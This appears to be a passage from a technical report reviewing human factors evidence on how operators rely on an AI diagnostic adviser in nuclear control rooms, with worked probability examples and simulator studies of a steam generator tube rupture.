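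The list is the format closest to the adviser's screen, and it did worst when the model was wrong. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the top item in 63 to 80 per cent of such cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the other formats. A ranked list may look as though someone has already considered the alternatives. But the comparison is rough, because the model made only a few mistakes, they fell on different cases in different formats, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong answer alone. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or wrong across formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A plant owner can conclude that the format is worth testing and that a ranked list is not a safe default.

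*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. In an older control room, the adviser's screen is in front of the operator and the confirming meters may be several steps away, so checking the advice can take more effort than accepting it.

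Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait for the AI's answer or commit to their own before seeing it. Buçinca et al. (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

Forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which left them no better off than people with no AI. The most effective designs are often the ones users find most frustrating, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes, and too much disruption can add to mental load. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric patients,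 in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias.

Asking for a first judgement before the advice appears is probably the best of these for a control room, because it preserves the crew's independent view. But the pathologists and the cadets both gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones.

This remedy also takes time, which the owner of a credited adviser wants to save. Completing the E-0 diagnosis first would take the crew past the 15-minute limit, so the owner would have to accept a quicker, weaker first judgement. The owner of a reference tool could adopt the remedy immediately.

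Seeing the aid fail had the largest effect of anything in Manzey's experiments, and giving operators that experience takes only simulator time. The evidence is still thin, because two errors among 44 students are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 15 per cent, and the test came at most about two hours after the first failure. Operators might forget the lesson within six months.

### How accurate the adviser would have to be

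An adviser that sometimes misleads people can still be worth having, if it is right often enough. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that a crew working alone diagnoses 90 per cent of accidents correctly. With the adviser, it is right 99 per cent of the time when the adviser is right, and 50 per cent when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser's accuracy is *a*, the crew's overall success rate is

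0.99 × *a* + 0.50 × (1 − *a*).

With an adviser that is 95 per cent accurate, the crew is right about 96.6 per cent of the time, well above its unaided 90. With one that is 70 per cent accurate, the figure drops to about 84 per cent, and the plant would be better off without it. The two cases cross where the formula equals 0.90:

*a* = (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) ≈ 0.82.

So the adviser has to be right about 82 per cent of the time to break even. In Manzey's first experiment, the break-even point was about 79 per cent. Students were right about 91 per cent of the time without the aid, nearly always when it gave a correct diagnosis, and 57 per cent of the time when it gave a wrong one. In the second experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were right 95 per cent of the time even when its diagnosis was wrong, so a wrong diagnosis did almost no harm. The break-even point therefore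 depends on the training as well as on the software.

A good model could comfortably beat 82 per cent, but average accuracy doesn't show which accidents it gets wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulated accidents are familiar types and 10 are unfamiliar, and that the adviser gets all the familiar ones right and half of the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 95 per cent and the crew's average is 96.6 per cent, as before. But while the crew is right 99 per cent of the time in familiar accidents, it is right only 74.5 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones, where it would be right 90 per cent of the time without the adviser.

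A crew would also do worse alone in an unfamiliar accident. If it succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, the adviser would help slightly, raising success to 74.5 per cent. But wrong advice might also do more damage, because the crew would have less knowledge of its own to set against it. If the crew succeeded only 30 per cent of the time after wrong advice, its overall success with the adviser would be 64.5 per cent, and the adviser would again be harmful. Whether the adviser helps or harms depends on how often the crew succeeds alone and how often it succeeds after wrong advice, and nobody has measured either for these accidents.

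Common events also dominate any average of the adviser's performance in use. A plant could collect years of correct suggestions about failed pumps and faulty sensors without learning how well the adviser performs in an event as rare as a tube rupture, while the crew would be learning to trust the adviser. A reviewer should therefore ask for the adviser's accuracy, and the crew's performance with and without it, separately for each type of accident that matters to the safety analysis. At least some of those accidents should come from outside the training data.

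### Students in short sessions

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. Engineering students resemble operators in some ways, and the task was more realistic than most laboratory tasks. But trust and habits develop over months or years at a plant, and the students had only a few hours to develop them. The researchers found only a small loss of manual skill, limited to students whose aid carried out the repairs, and they think this may underestimate the loss in the real world.

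The error rates in these experiments are also unrealistically high. The aid in the first experiment was wrong once in 19 faults, the radiologists' suggestions were wrong about a quarter of the time, and the cadets' advice was wrong about half the time. With a reliable adviser, a licensed operator might work for several years without seeing it make a serious mistake outside the simulator, and a short session cannot show how carefully that operator would still check its advice.

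Licensed crews should do better than these figures in some respects. They know their plant, train regularly in simulators, and risk losing their licences. Their procedures also have them check the instruments whether or not they believe the advice. They could do worse in other respects, because a real accident brings more alarms, noise and fear. Experience does not necessarily protect them either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

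Most importantly, the students, cadets and doctors in these experiments made their decisions alone. In a control room, a colleague might catch a wrong suggestion, or the whole crew might accept it from the same screen and be more confident because they agree. Experiments on individuals can't show which happens more often, so an owner who multiplies a laboratory error rate by some factor for "a second person checking" is guessing at that factor.

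## Simulator experiments on automation and situation awareness

Simulator experiments come closer to a control room than the laboratory tasks do, because participants have to run a plant while a fault develops. Most simulator researchers have measured how well operators know the state of the plant and how hard they are working, rather than how many people follow wrong advice. An AI adviser could affect both measures even if it were always right. A crew that reads the adviser's ranking and looks at the panels less will know less about the plant, and nobody may notice until the ranking is wrong.

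### Measuring awareness and workload

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the important facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. In a tube rupture, an operator might notice that the water level in one steam generator is rising, understand that one of its tubes has broken, and predict that the generator will fill up unless the crew acts. Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they measure it indirectly.

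| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze questions (SAGAT) | Stops the simulator without warning and asks about the plant | The pause breaks up the work, and the answers cover only one moment |
| Live questions (SPAM) | Asks while the plant keeps running | Questions add work and can hint at where to look |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | Asks operators afterwards how well they understood the situation | People cannot rate what they failed to notice |
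| Eye tracking | Records where operators look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are | Operators can look at a meter without taking in the reading, and pupils also react to light |
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX) | Asks for ratings afterwards on six scales, such as mental demand and frustration | One score covers the whole run and depends on memory |
| Body sensors | Records brain activity, heart rate or sweating | Talking and moving also change the signals |
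| Second task | Adds a small job and treats slow responses as a sign of overload | Operators may simply neglect it |

Freezing the simulator to question the crew is the most direct test of awareness, since the researcher can compare each answer with the simulator's record. But the score depends heavily on which questions are asked. For example, a crew that expects a question about containment pressure will watch it.

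Some students in Manzey's laboratory looked at every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, so eye tracking would have recorded their checks as thorough.

An owner's evidence on workload will probably include NASA-TLX scores. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues write in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that many licensees use this questionnaire. They add that operators can fill it in only after the task, and that it treats attention as a single pool although people seem to draw on several. A crew might report a moderate workload for a 30-minute tube rupture even if the supervisor was overloaded for the two minutes when the adviser's suggestion interrupted procedure E-0.

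### Emergency procedures on paper and on screens

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the same accident as the hypothetical adviser's example, a ruptured steam generator tube. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects each handled it alone on a four-screen simulator. None had operated a plant, but each had three hours of training and at least three practice runs.

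Every student used three kinds of procedure in random order: paper, electronic, and computer-based. The electronic version showed the paper pages on a screen, with links between them. The computer-based version also displayed the readings and controls needed for each step. The researchers froze each run once, at a random moment, for three minutes of questions, and collected NASA-TLX ratings at the end.

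| Compared with paper | Electronic | Computer-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 5.3 points lower (could be chance) | 16.5 points lower |
| Questions on perceiving | 9.4 points lower | 18.8 points lower |
| Questions on understanding | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Questions on predicting | 4.4 points lower (could be chance) | 18.1 points lower |
| Operating performance score | 6.6 points higher | 21.9 points higher |

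Workload fell at each step from paper to computer-based procedures, but only physical demand differed significantly among the six NASA-TLX scales. The software spared the students a lot of page-turning and searching across screens, but they did not report significantly less mental demand, the kind of demand an AI adviser would relieve.

Qing and colleagues think that the students using computer-based procedures watched mainly one screen and neglected the other three. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not track eye movements. If it is right, it complicates one remedy for the adviser's screen, listing the readings behind the ranking. The list would help operators check the advice, but it would also give them less reason to look at the panels, where they might notice something the list leaves out.

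The students performed best with the procedures that gave them the lowest situation awareness, because those procedures contained no errors. Poor awareness would be expected to hurt performance when the software fails and the operator has to take over, but the experiment did not include a failure. It shows that students lost awareness under these conditions, but not how much that loss would affect their performance after a failure.

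Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the work to automate in another steam generator experiment, reported in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. They defined a scale of degrees of automation based on the steps an operator goes through in making a decision, then compared several degrees in a simulated control task. The two that performed best were "consensual operation", in which, as the name suggests, software and operator have to agree, and a degree with high automation.

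Yang and colleagues judged the options by their combined effectiveness. In Qing's experiment, performance rose while awareness fell, and a combined score could have hidden the fall. A reviewer who receives a combined score from an owner should ask for the separate measures behind it.

### An AI decision aid in a chemical plant

The closest test of AI advice in a control room setting used a simulated formaldehyde plant. For *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and divided them into four groups. The first group had paper procedures and a list of alarms all in white. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus an AI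 decision aid.

Each participant sat at three screens and dealt with three faults, one after another, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to cut the pump's power while a backup started. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and the reactor could overheat.

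The aid used a model, built mainly from physical equations, of the plant's likely faults and their consequences. It compared possible actions over the next ten minutes and recommended the one with the best expected outcome. A second program, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact setting, such as 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The aid used that setting only if it fell within the range the main model recommended. This design makes the aid easier to check than an adviser that relies on a learned model throughout.

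The team then compared 25 people who had the aid with 23 who did not. Those with the aid responded faster and performed better on the two easier faults, but the groups did not differ significantly on the hardest. Both groups had about the same overall NASA-TLX workload scores, although those with the aid reported less frustration. Their heart rates were also lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The team concluded that the aid reduced workload, but these results only weakly support that.

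The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own situation awareness. But when the researchers asked questions during the run and scored the answers from 1 to 5, the people with the aid did worse overall.

Part of that gap may come from the questions, which differed enough between the two groups to make their scores hard to compare. Early in each run, the researchers asked the group without the aid which of two alarms they should check first, and why. They asked the group with the aid what the decision support system was about. Later they asked the group without the aid why an alarm had come on and what they intended to do, and the group with the aid what the AI's suggestion concerned and whether it was clear.

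After the intervention, though, both groups answered the same question about what would now change in the system and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on it too. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the aid left people with a poorer grasp of the plant, but the researchers who scored the answers could hardly avoid knowing who had the aid, which weakens the result.

The team also watched how people used the aid. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the aid only when they were running out of time. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away. People who tried to follow the aid and the procedure together sometimes got confused and thought the two conflicted, and some of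 them then stopped using the aid.

A supervisor reading E-0 aloud while a screen proposes a step from a different procedure would be in much the same position. The students could drop whichever source they liked less, but a licensed crew has to follow its emergency procedures, so it should drop the adviser if the two seem to conflict. An owner could accept that with a reference tool but not with a credited adviser, because the safety analysis would assume that the crew used the adviser.

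The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice. On the two harder faults, the aid's first recommendation did not solve the problem, and the aid then made another. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many people would have stuck with a wrong diagnosis. It also simulated a chemical plant, and participants had one hour of training and worked without a crew.

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a simpler aid for nuclear operators that used fixed rules to help pick the right abnormal procedure. Graduate students played the operators. With the aid, they decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less workload, but the researchers did not measure situation awareness. The formaldehyde aid would also have looked like a modest success on these measures alone.

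### The NRC's own test facility

Much of the NRC's human factors guidance rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and the military. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason the agency collects nuclear data in its own simulators. The project began in 2012 and has sites at NRC headquarters in Maryland and at the University of Central Florida.

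Licensed operators are expensive and hard to recruit, so the researchers mostly trained university students to play a reactor operator. They simplified the panels, had members of the research team play the other crew roles from a script, and limited the work to tasks a novice can do by following rules or using practised skills. In *checking*, the student finds an instrument or control and confirms its state. In *detection*, the student watches a reading for change. In *response implementation*, the student opens or closes something.

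The early experiments compared desktop displays with touchscreens, and detection was always the hardest of the three tasks. The researchers later repeated the work with former licensed operators on a full-scale simulator and found a similar workload pattern, with some differences in detail.

The facility has left out diagnosis because students lack the knowledge for it. An AI adviser would share that job with the crew, so the existing method would need different participants to test one.

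Watkins and colleagues added automation in two experiments, both of which used a modified emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power. The researchers had removed the plant physics from the simulator so every student would see the same events. Software evaluated each step, for instance by indicating that a valve was shut. The researchers made it wrong on some steps and told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

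One experiment, with 45 students and 25 steps, compared operation by consent, where the student had to approve or override each evaluation, with operation by exception, where the software moved on unless the student overrode it in time. The students responded faster under exception, in 7.3 seconds on average against 8.8, but rated the time pressure higher, at 28 out of 100 against 19. Watkins and colleagues had expected the higher level of automation to reduce workload. They suggest that keeping track of the time limit was itself demanding.

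The other experiment had 31 students and 45 steps, all under consent, and the software was wrong on six steps. The students were right on 83 per cent of detection steps and on 92 to 97 per cent of the others. At the same time, they had to tap any of 12 gauges that fell below a set level, and they caught only 58 per cent of these drops. Their average workload was about 17 out of 100, so overload was not the cause. Watkins and colleagues suggest that too little work may be a bigger problem than too much in highly automated control rooms. An adviser that watches the whole plant could leave operators with even less to do on quiet shifts.

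These experiments gave people wrong automated evaluations. Watkins and colleagues define the error of accepting one but do not report how often it happened, so the experiments do not answer the most important question about the adviser, which is how often operators would accept its wrong advice. Their figure for "automation dependence" does not give this rate either, because on the checking steps they calculated it with the same formula as accuracy.

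Students were right on about 94 per cent of the 17 checking steps, or roughly one mistake per run, and the software was wrong on two of those steps. Students could therefore have accepted anywhere from none of the software's wrong evaluations, if all their mistakes were on other steps, to nearly half, if every mistake came from accepting one. An owner who reported only a crew's overall accuracy with the adviser would leave a reviewer with the same uncertainty.

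The facility has not tested AI advice. The software in these experiments followed a script and evaluated one step at a time, while an AI adviser would interpret dozens of readings and identify an accident. Watkins and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness. They list AI as a subject for future research, including how much operators trust it and how it affects teamwork, and they plan to study situation awareness over longer periods of monitoring.

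### Licensed crews in full-scope simulators

The experiments with the most realistic conditions come from Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, where Bye also works, and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto. Their 2019 paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They tested automation transparency, the principle that operators should be able to see what automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has.

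In two of the experiments, the researchers made the automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection limits, visible to the crews. The crews benefited, as the principle predicts. In the remaining experiment, software carried out procedure steps and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to automation that behaves more like an agent.

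The hypothetical adviser falls between these cases, but it seems closer to the software that ran procedures because, although it does not act, it works at the level of the whole plant and has its own screen. A display can show everything an operator needs to know about a level controller, but the reasons for diagnosing one accident rather than another are much harder to take in at a glance. Showing a controller's state helps a crew, but an owner should not assume from this that showing the adviser's reasoning will too.

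Showing operators more information can also have drawbacks. Watkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, published in 2010, in which a transparent interface improved operators' awareness and their trust in the automation. Their overall performance did not change, but they became worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because the display took attention they needed for the plant.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the evidence for the most ambitious model of transparency, which US military researchers developed for intelligent software agents. Of the experiments that reported situation awareness, one found small improvements and another found none. The paper concluded that the evidence for the model's predictions was "not compelling", and it raised the same question about computerized operator support systems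 such as the adviser. Guideline 9.3-6, on giving operators the basis for a recommendation, therefore has less support than it might seem to have. It may still be worth keeping, because operators cannot check a suggestion without knowing its basis, but NRC reviewers should not rely on it to protect situation awareness.

The same two researchers have also challenged the idea that more automation reduces operators' situation awareness. This idea is nicknamed the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, had found that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because operators have lost track of the situation.

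In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested these predictions with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. They did not find the trade-off and thought the evidence for it was weak in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results did not support such a strong conclusion. Several of them, including Manzey, had worked on the meta-analysis.

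The disagreement is partly about method. Jamieson and Skraaning subtitled a 2018 talk "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". In a later reply to another critic, they describe twenty years of realistic simulator studies and say they prefer to build knowledge from these rather than from models of "questionable predictive value". Their opponents think a general effect can exist even if one realistic study misses it.

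A study with few participants can easily miss an effect. Watkins and colleagues calculate that with 31 students, each tested in both conditions, they had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. By the same method, a study of eight crews would have a chance of less than 25 per cent. Full-scope experiments rarely have many crews, because each crew takes several licensed people away from their plant. Finding no difference in such a study is therefore weak evidence that none exists, while a difference that does show up is probably large.

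### Why the results clash

Workload fell with automation in Qing's experiment, where the software took away the work of searching for readings. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also found that workload fell in a complex control task, both in normal running and during disruptions. In Watkins's experiment, time pressure rose at the higher level of automation, but that level left the students to check each step and added a time limit. An AI adviser would take away some of the diagnosis and add the work of checking its suggestions, so its net effect on workload could go either way.

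The results on situation awareness at first seem to divide more simply, by expertise. Qing's students and the formaldehyde participants had lower situation awareness when software helped them, while Jamieson and Skraaning found no such loss among expert operators. A plausible explanation is that experienced operators scan the panels from habit and know which readings matter, whereas students with a few hours of training rely on whatever the screen shows.

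However, these experiments cannot establish that explanation, because the experts also had a full-scope simulator and a different kind of automation, and the researchers measured different things. The NRC's work with former operators comes closest to a direct comparison of experts and students, and it covered workload on rule-based tasks. Watkins and colleagues say the facility has not compared experts and students on trust.

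Experience cannot fully explain the differences, because Skraaning and Jamieson used licensed crews and a full-scope simulator in all three transparency experiments, and the results still varied with the kind of automation. Watkins and colleagues cite a similar case from 2009, in which automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not when operators were resetting alarms. The task and the automation seem to matter at least as much as the operator.

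These participants also did not work in real crews. Qing's students and the formaldehyde participants worked alone, and the NRC's students worked with scripted colleagues who could not step in to help as a real crew might.

None of these experiments gave licensed operators a wrong diagnosis from a learned model. An owner might still cite Jamieson and Skraaning to argue that the adviser will not harm awareness, so awareness need not be measured. But their experts were doing control tasks, whereas the adviser would help with diagnosis. The formaldehyde experiment is closer to diagnosis, and in it the people with the aid were worse at predicting what the plant would do next.

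## Conflicting advice during a plant transient

Advice from software is most likely to clash with the instruments when an instrument has failed. In its guidance on choosing test scenarios, the NRC's NUREG-0711 describes a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors on the secondary (steam) side have also failed. The crew has lost the main sign of a rupture and could attribute the other signs, slight changes in pressure and level in the reactor's own water loop, to other causes. Procedures can deal with the symptoms, but to recognise the cause, operators may have to work out which failures could combine to produce them.

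### A ruptured tube without a radiation alarm

In the timeline below, a tube breaks in steam generator B at minute 0, with the reactor at full power. The order and rough pace of the E-0 steps come from a simulator study at Halden in Norway. The rest is invented, including the three versions of the adviser's screen, which show the top-ranked fault.

| Minute | On the panels | In the procedures | Adviser is right | Adviser is wrong | Adviser changes its answer |
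|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pressurizer level and pressure falling, no radiation alarm | Abnormal procedure for a leak | Leak in containment, 45% | Leak in containment, 70% | Leak in containment, 60% |
| 5 | Reactor trips, safety injection starts, water levels in all generators drop off the scale | Start E-0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 10 | B's level back on the scale, above the others | Check that automatic protection has worked | Rupture in B, 70% | Leak in containment, 75% | Rupture in B, 55% |
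| 14 | Radiation normal; B's level rising more slowly after the crew cuts its feedwater | Check for radiation, find none, carry on | Rupture in B, 75% | Leak in containment, 80% | Leak in containment, 50% |
| 17 | Reactor pressure almost steady | If pressure is stable or rising, start shutting down safety injection; if not, carry on | Rupture in B, 85% | Leak in containment, 75% | Rupture in B, 60% |
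| 20 | B's level still rising | If a generator's level is rising uncontrollably, go to the tube rupture procedure | Rupture in B, 95% | Leak in containment, 60% | Rupture in B, 80% |

For the first few minutes, the crew knows that the reactor is losing water but not where the water is going. If the radiation monitors had been working, an alarm would have pointed to a steam generator almost at once.

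The crew can detect the rupture by following E-0, but only late, through a radiation check at about minute 14 and a water level check a few steps later. Between the two checks, the crew has to decide whether to shut down safety injection. An operator who reads the pressure as steady will leave E-0 before reaching the level check. The procedure for shutting down injection has a foldout page of conditions to watch for, including a rising steam generator water level, but it helps only if someone reads it.

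If the adviser is right, it has diagnosed the ruptured tube about ten minutes before E-0 would lead the crew to it, but its diagnosis contradicts the radiation display. The supervisor has good reason to doubt it, because a ruptured tube should produce radiation. A careful crew could reject the correct diagnosis for most of those ten minutes.

If every tube rupture in its training data came with high radiation, the adviser could wrongly rank a rupture as unlikely when the radiation reading is normal. At minute 14 the adviser, the display and the procedure all point away from a rupture, so the crew seems to have three reasons to move on, but all three depend on the same failed monitors. The contrary evidence is on other panels, which show normal pressure and radiation in containment and too high a level in B.

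In the last column, the crew causes one of the changes. It cuts the feedwater to B, the level rises more slowly, and the model treats this as a sign that the tube is intact. An adviser should keep updating its ranking as evidence comes in, but the supervisor may have heard "rupture in B" at minute 11 and still be planning around it at minute 14. The adviser's screen met guideline 9.3-10 earlier because its ranking changed silently, but here a silent change could leave the crew working from an old answer. The screen could list each change with its time and the reading behind it, although that gives a busy crew more to read.

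### Fourteen crews without an adviser

In 2006, Halden researchers had 14 licensed crews work through a harder version of this accident. The NRC published the results as part of an international project to test methods of human reliability analysis. Each crew had a shift supervisor and two operators, and their home plant used procedures based on the Westinghouse guidelines. Every crew handled an ordinary tube rupture and, in a separate run, one in which a steam line broke at almost the same moment and the secondary radiation readings failed.

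| | Ordinary rupture | Rupture with a steam line break and failed radiation readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time to isolate the generator | 10 to 21 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| Median time | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Crews that missed the study's time limit | 1 of 14 (limit 20 minutes) | 7 of 14 (limit 25 minutes) |
| Average time from starting E-0 to entering the tube rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |

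In the ordinary rupture, all 14 crews moved to the tube rupture procedure at the radiation check. In the harder one, they took several routes. Six went to the procedure for shutting down safety injection, and four of those later returned to E-0 and restarted the diagnosis. Nine crews eventually entered the tube rupture procedure without a step requiring it, mostly because the water level in one generator was rising relative to the others.

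The crews also disagreed among themselves. In one, the supervisor favoured shutting down injection, while an operator suggested the tube rupture procedure. The crew could not explain why the level was high when there was no radiation, and the supervisor chose the tube rupture procedure after several minutes of discussion. Another crew blamed the level on a broken feedwater line and sent someone into the plant to look for water.

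Most of the crews, and perhaps all of them, overlooked that automatic valves had closed the steam lines after the break, so monitors on those lines could not have detected the radiation even if they had been working. The normal reading was therefore almost no evidence of whether a tube had ruptured.

An adviser could have helped these crews by pointing out that the level was rising in a generator whose feedwater was shut off. A fixed rule could make that comparison. A learned model would need training cases with failed monitors, which its designers might not think to include.

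The steam line break itself complicated the diagnosis, so the missing readings cannot account for the whole delay. The simulator also used screens, while the crews' home plant had panels, and the report warns against treating the times as typical of the home plant. But each crew's run on the ordinary rupture is a fair baseline, and the difference in times is large.

### What a suggestion is worth

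Even a good adviser can be wrong most of the times it names a rare accident. Suppose that it names a tube rupture in 95 per cent of the cases where a tube has ruptured, and wrongly in 5 per cent of the cases where it has not. The chance that its call is right is

(0.95 × *p*) / (0.95 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance of a rupture before anyone looks at the screen.

If tube ruptures cause 100 of 1,000 events that look alike to the crew (*p* = 10 per cent), the adviser correctly reports a rupture in 95 of those and wrongly reports a rupture in 45 of the other 900. About 68 per cent of its 140 rupture reports are therefore correct. If ruptures cause only 10 of the 1,000 events (*p* = 1 per cent), it makes about 9.5 correct reports and 49.5 false ones, so about 16 per cent are correct. If a rupture causes only one of the 1,000, about 2 per cent are correct.

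The right value of *p* depends on when the software starts giving advice. Tube ruptures are rare among all reactor trips, so an adviser that ranked faults after every trip would make many false calls. Ruptures are much more common among trips in which the reactor is also losing water.

Better detection would hardly help when ruptures are rare. If the adviser caught every rupture, its calls at *p* = 1 per cent would be right 17 per cent of the time instead of 16. To reach 68 per cent, it would have to cut its false-call rate from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent, or one in 220. An owner who reports only how many ruptures the software detects therefore leaves out the more important number, the false-call rate.

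A call that is right 16 per cent of the time is enough to justify having one person spend a few minutes sampling the water in generator B, but not enough to justify isolating B, which is probably healthy.

The same arithmetic affects the percentage on the screen. If tube ruptures made up 10 per cent of the training cases but only 1 per cent of real events, the adviser could show 68 per cent when the true probability was 16 per cent. Its owner could still find it well calibrated in a simulator test that used the same mix of accidents as the training. Designers can correct for this if they know the real frequencies, but they often have only estimates for combinations of failures.

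Operators can also count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the crew has noticed B's high level and already thinks a rupture is likely. The adviser then diagnoses a rupture, largely because of the same level. The crew should not become much more confident, because it has learned little.

### When the adviser and the display share a sensor

Double counting is most dangerous when the shared reading is false. Suppose that, after the trip, the crew thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a tube rupture. Assume, for illustration, that the radiation display reads normal in 5 per cent of ruptures, because monitors have failed or steam lines are closed, and in 95 per cent of other accidents. A normal reading then divides the odds of a rupture by 19, which lowers its probability from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

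Then the adviser also ranks the rupture low. If its error rates were the same and its evidence fully separate, the odds of a rupture would shrink by another factor of 19, and the probability would fall to about 0.3 per cent, or one in 360. But if the adviser takes its answer from the same monitors, its agreement adds no information and the chance of a rupture is still one in 20. A crew that treats the two as independent evidence will underestimate that chance by a factor of about 18.

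A real adviser would fall between these extremes, since it also uses level and pressure readings. The crew can't easily tell how much a particular ranking depends on the radiation reading. The designers could measure this beforehand by feeding the model a false normal radiation reading in simulated ruptures and recording how far the ranking moved. They could also have the software recalculate the ranking without each sensor in turn and flag any answer that depends on just one. This check would have been useful at Three Mile Island, where a single indication misled the crew about the relief valve. The check would not help if several sensors failed from the same cause.

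Disagreement between the adviser and the plant's displays is often more informative than agreement. When the adviser ranks a rupture first and the radiation display reads normal, at least one of them is misleading, and the crew has a specific question to settle. An interface that gave only a single answer would hide this conflict from the crew.

### Crews with missing or false information

Licensed crews also tend to settle on one explanation, even without software to suggest it. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-examined 2014 recordings of five crews at Halden. In one scenario, a small leak started in one steam generator, and then a tube in another ruptured. The rupture masked the leak, and the crews could explain the radiation from the first generator as "shine", meaning radiation from the ruptured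 generator next door.

Two of the five crews found both leaks. The best-scoring crew kept saying "generator or generators" in its meetings and followed up on its requests for information. The other successful crew learned of the second leak only because someone in the plant phoned with a sample result. Two more crews requested samples but never called back for the results, and they dropped the idea of a second leak. Some crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking without considering that both might be.

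In the remaining crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times testing the other generator, but the supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea. Crews with a technical advisor did no better overall than crews without one. That is discouraging for an AI advisor, which would do much the same job with less standing with the crew. But with so few crews, the comparison shows only that having an advisor did not guarantee a better result.

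All the crews tried to get samples at first, but all except one gave up on this after entering the emergency procedures. Andersen and colleagues suggest that procedures which don't require a diagnosis may discourage crews from looking for one. In a second scenario, the crews that searched for leaks beyond what the procedures required worked through the procedures about as fast as the others. The study was exploratory, relying on one expert's scores of five crews, and the simulated plant did not fully match the crews' own plants, so the suggestion needs further testing. Nystad (2020) similarly warns in *Humans in incident response*, a set of slides from the Halden laboratory, that operators may go passively through a procedure when they should also be interpreting the situation and forming hypotheses.

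In a more reassuring study at Idaho National Laboratory, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), two licensed operators handled leaks from the reactor's water loop while some displays falsely showed normal readings. In every run, the operators and the automatic safety systems together kept the core cooled. The operators' workload ratings did not differ significantly between true and false displays.

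The operators said that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis comes once the plant is stable. They had spent the first day trying to diagnose the faults, then went back to following the procedures. They noticed that some indicators were wrong, and one of them joked about a cyberattack.

These results come from a single two-person crew, which is smaller than usual. The operators did the true-display runs first, while they were still struggling to find the right panels, which probably raised the workload ratings for those runs. The main measure was whether the core had enough cooling. A crew can keep the core cool through a tube rupture and still release radioactive steam for 20 minutes longer than it should, so the study supports relying on procedures to protect the core but provides little evidence about how quickly a crew would isolate a steam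 generator.

The Halden laboratory has since studied false information more directly, in an exploratory simulator study by Nystad and colleagues on the conditions for continuing to operate during a cyberattack. The study is listed in the programme of the American Nuclear Society's *14th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025). An AI adviser would be a poor guide to when to stop operating, because it would rely on the same suspect data. Adams and colleagues point out that operators also have analog meters and local displays in the plant, and a crew that doubts its screens could turn to these.

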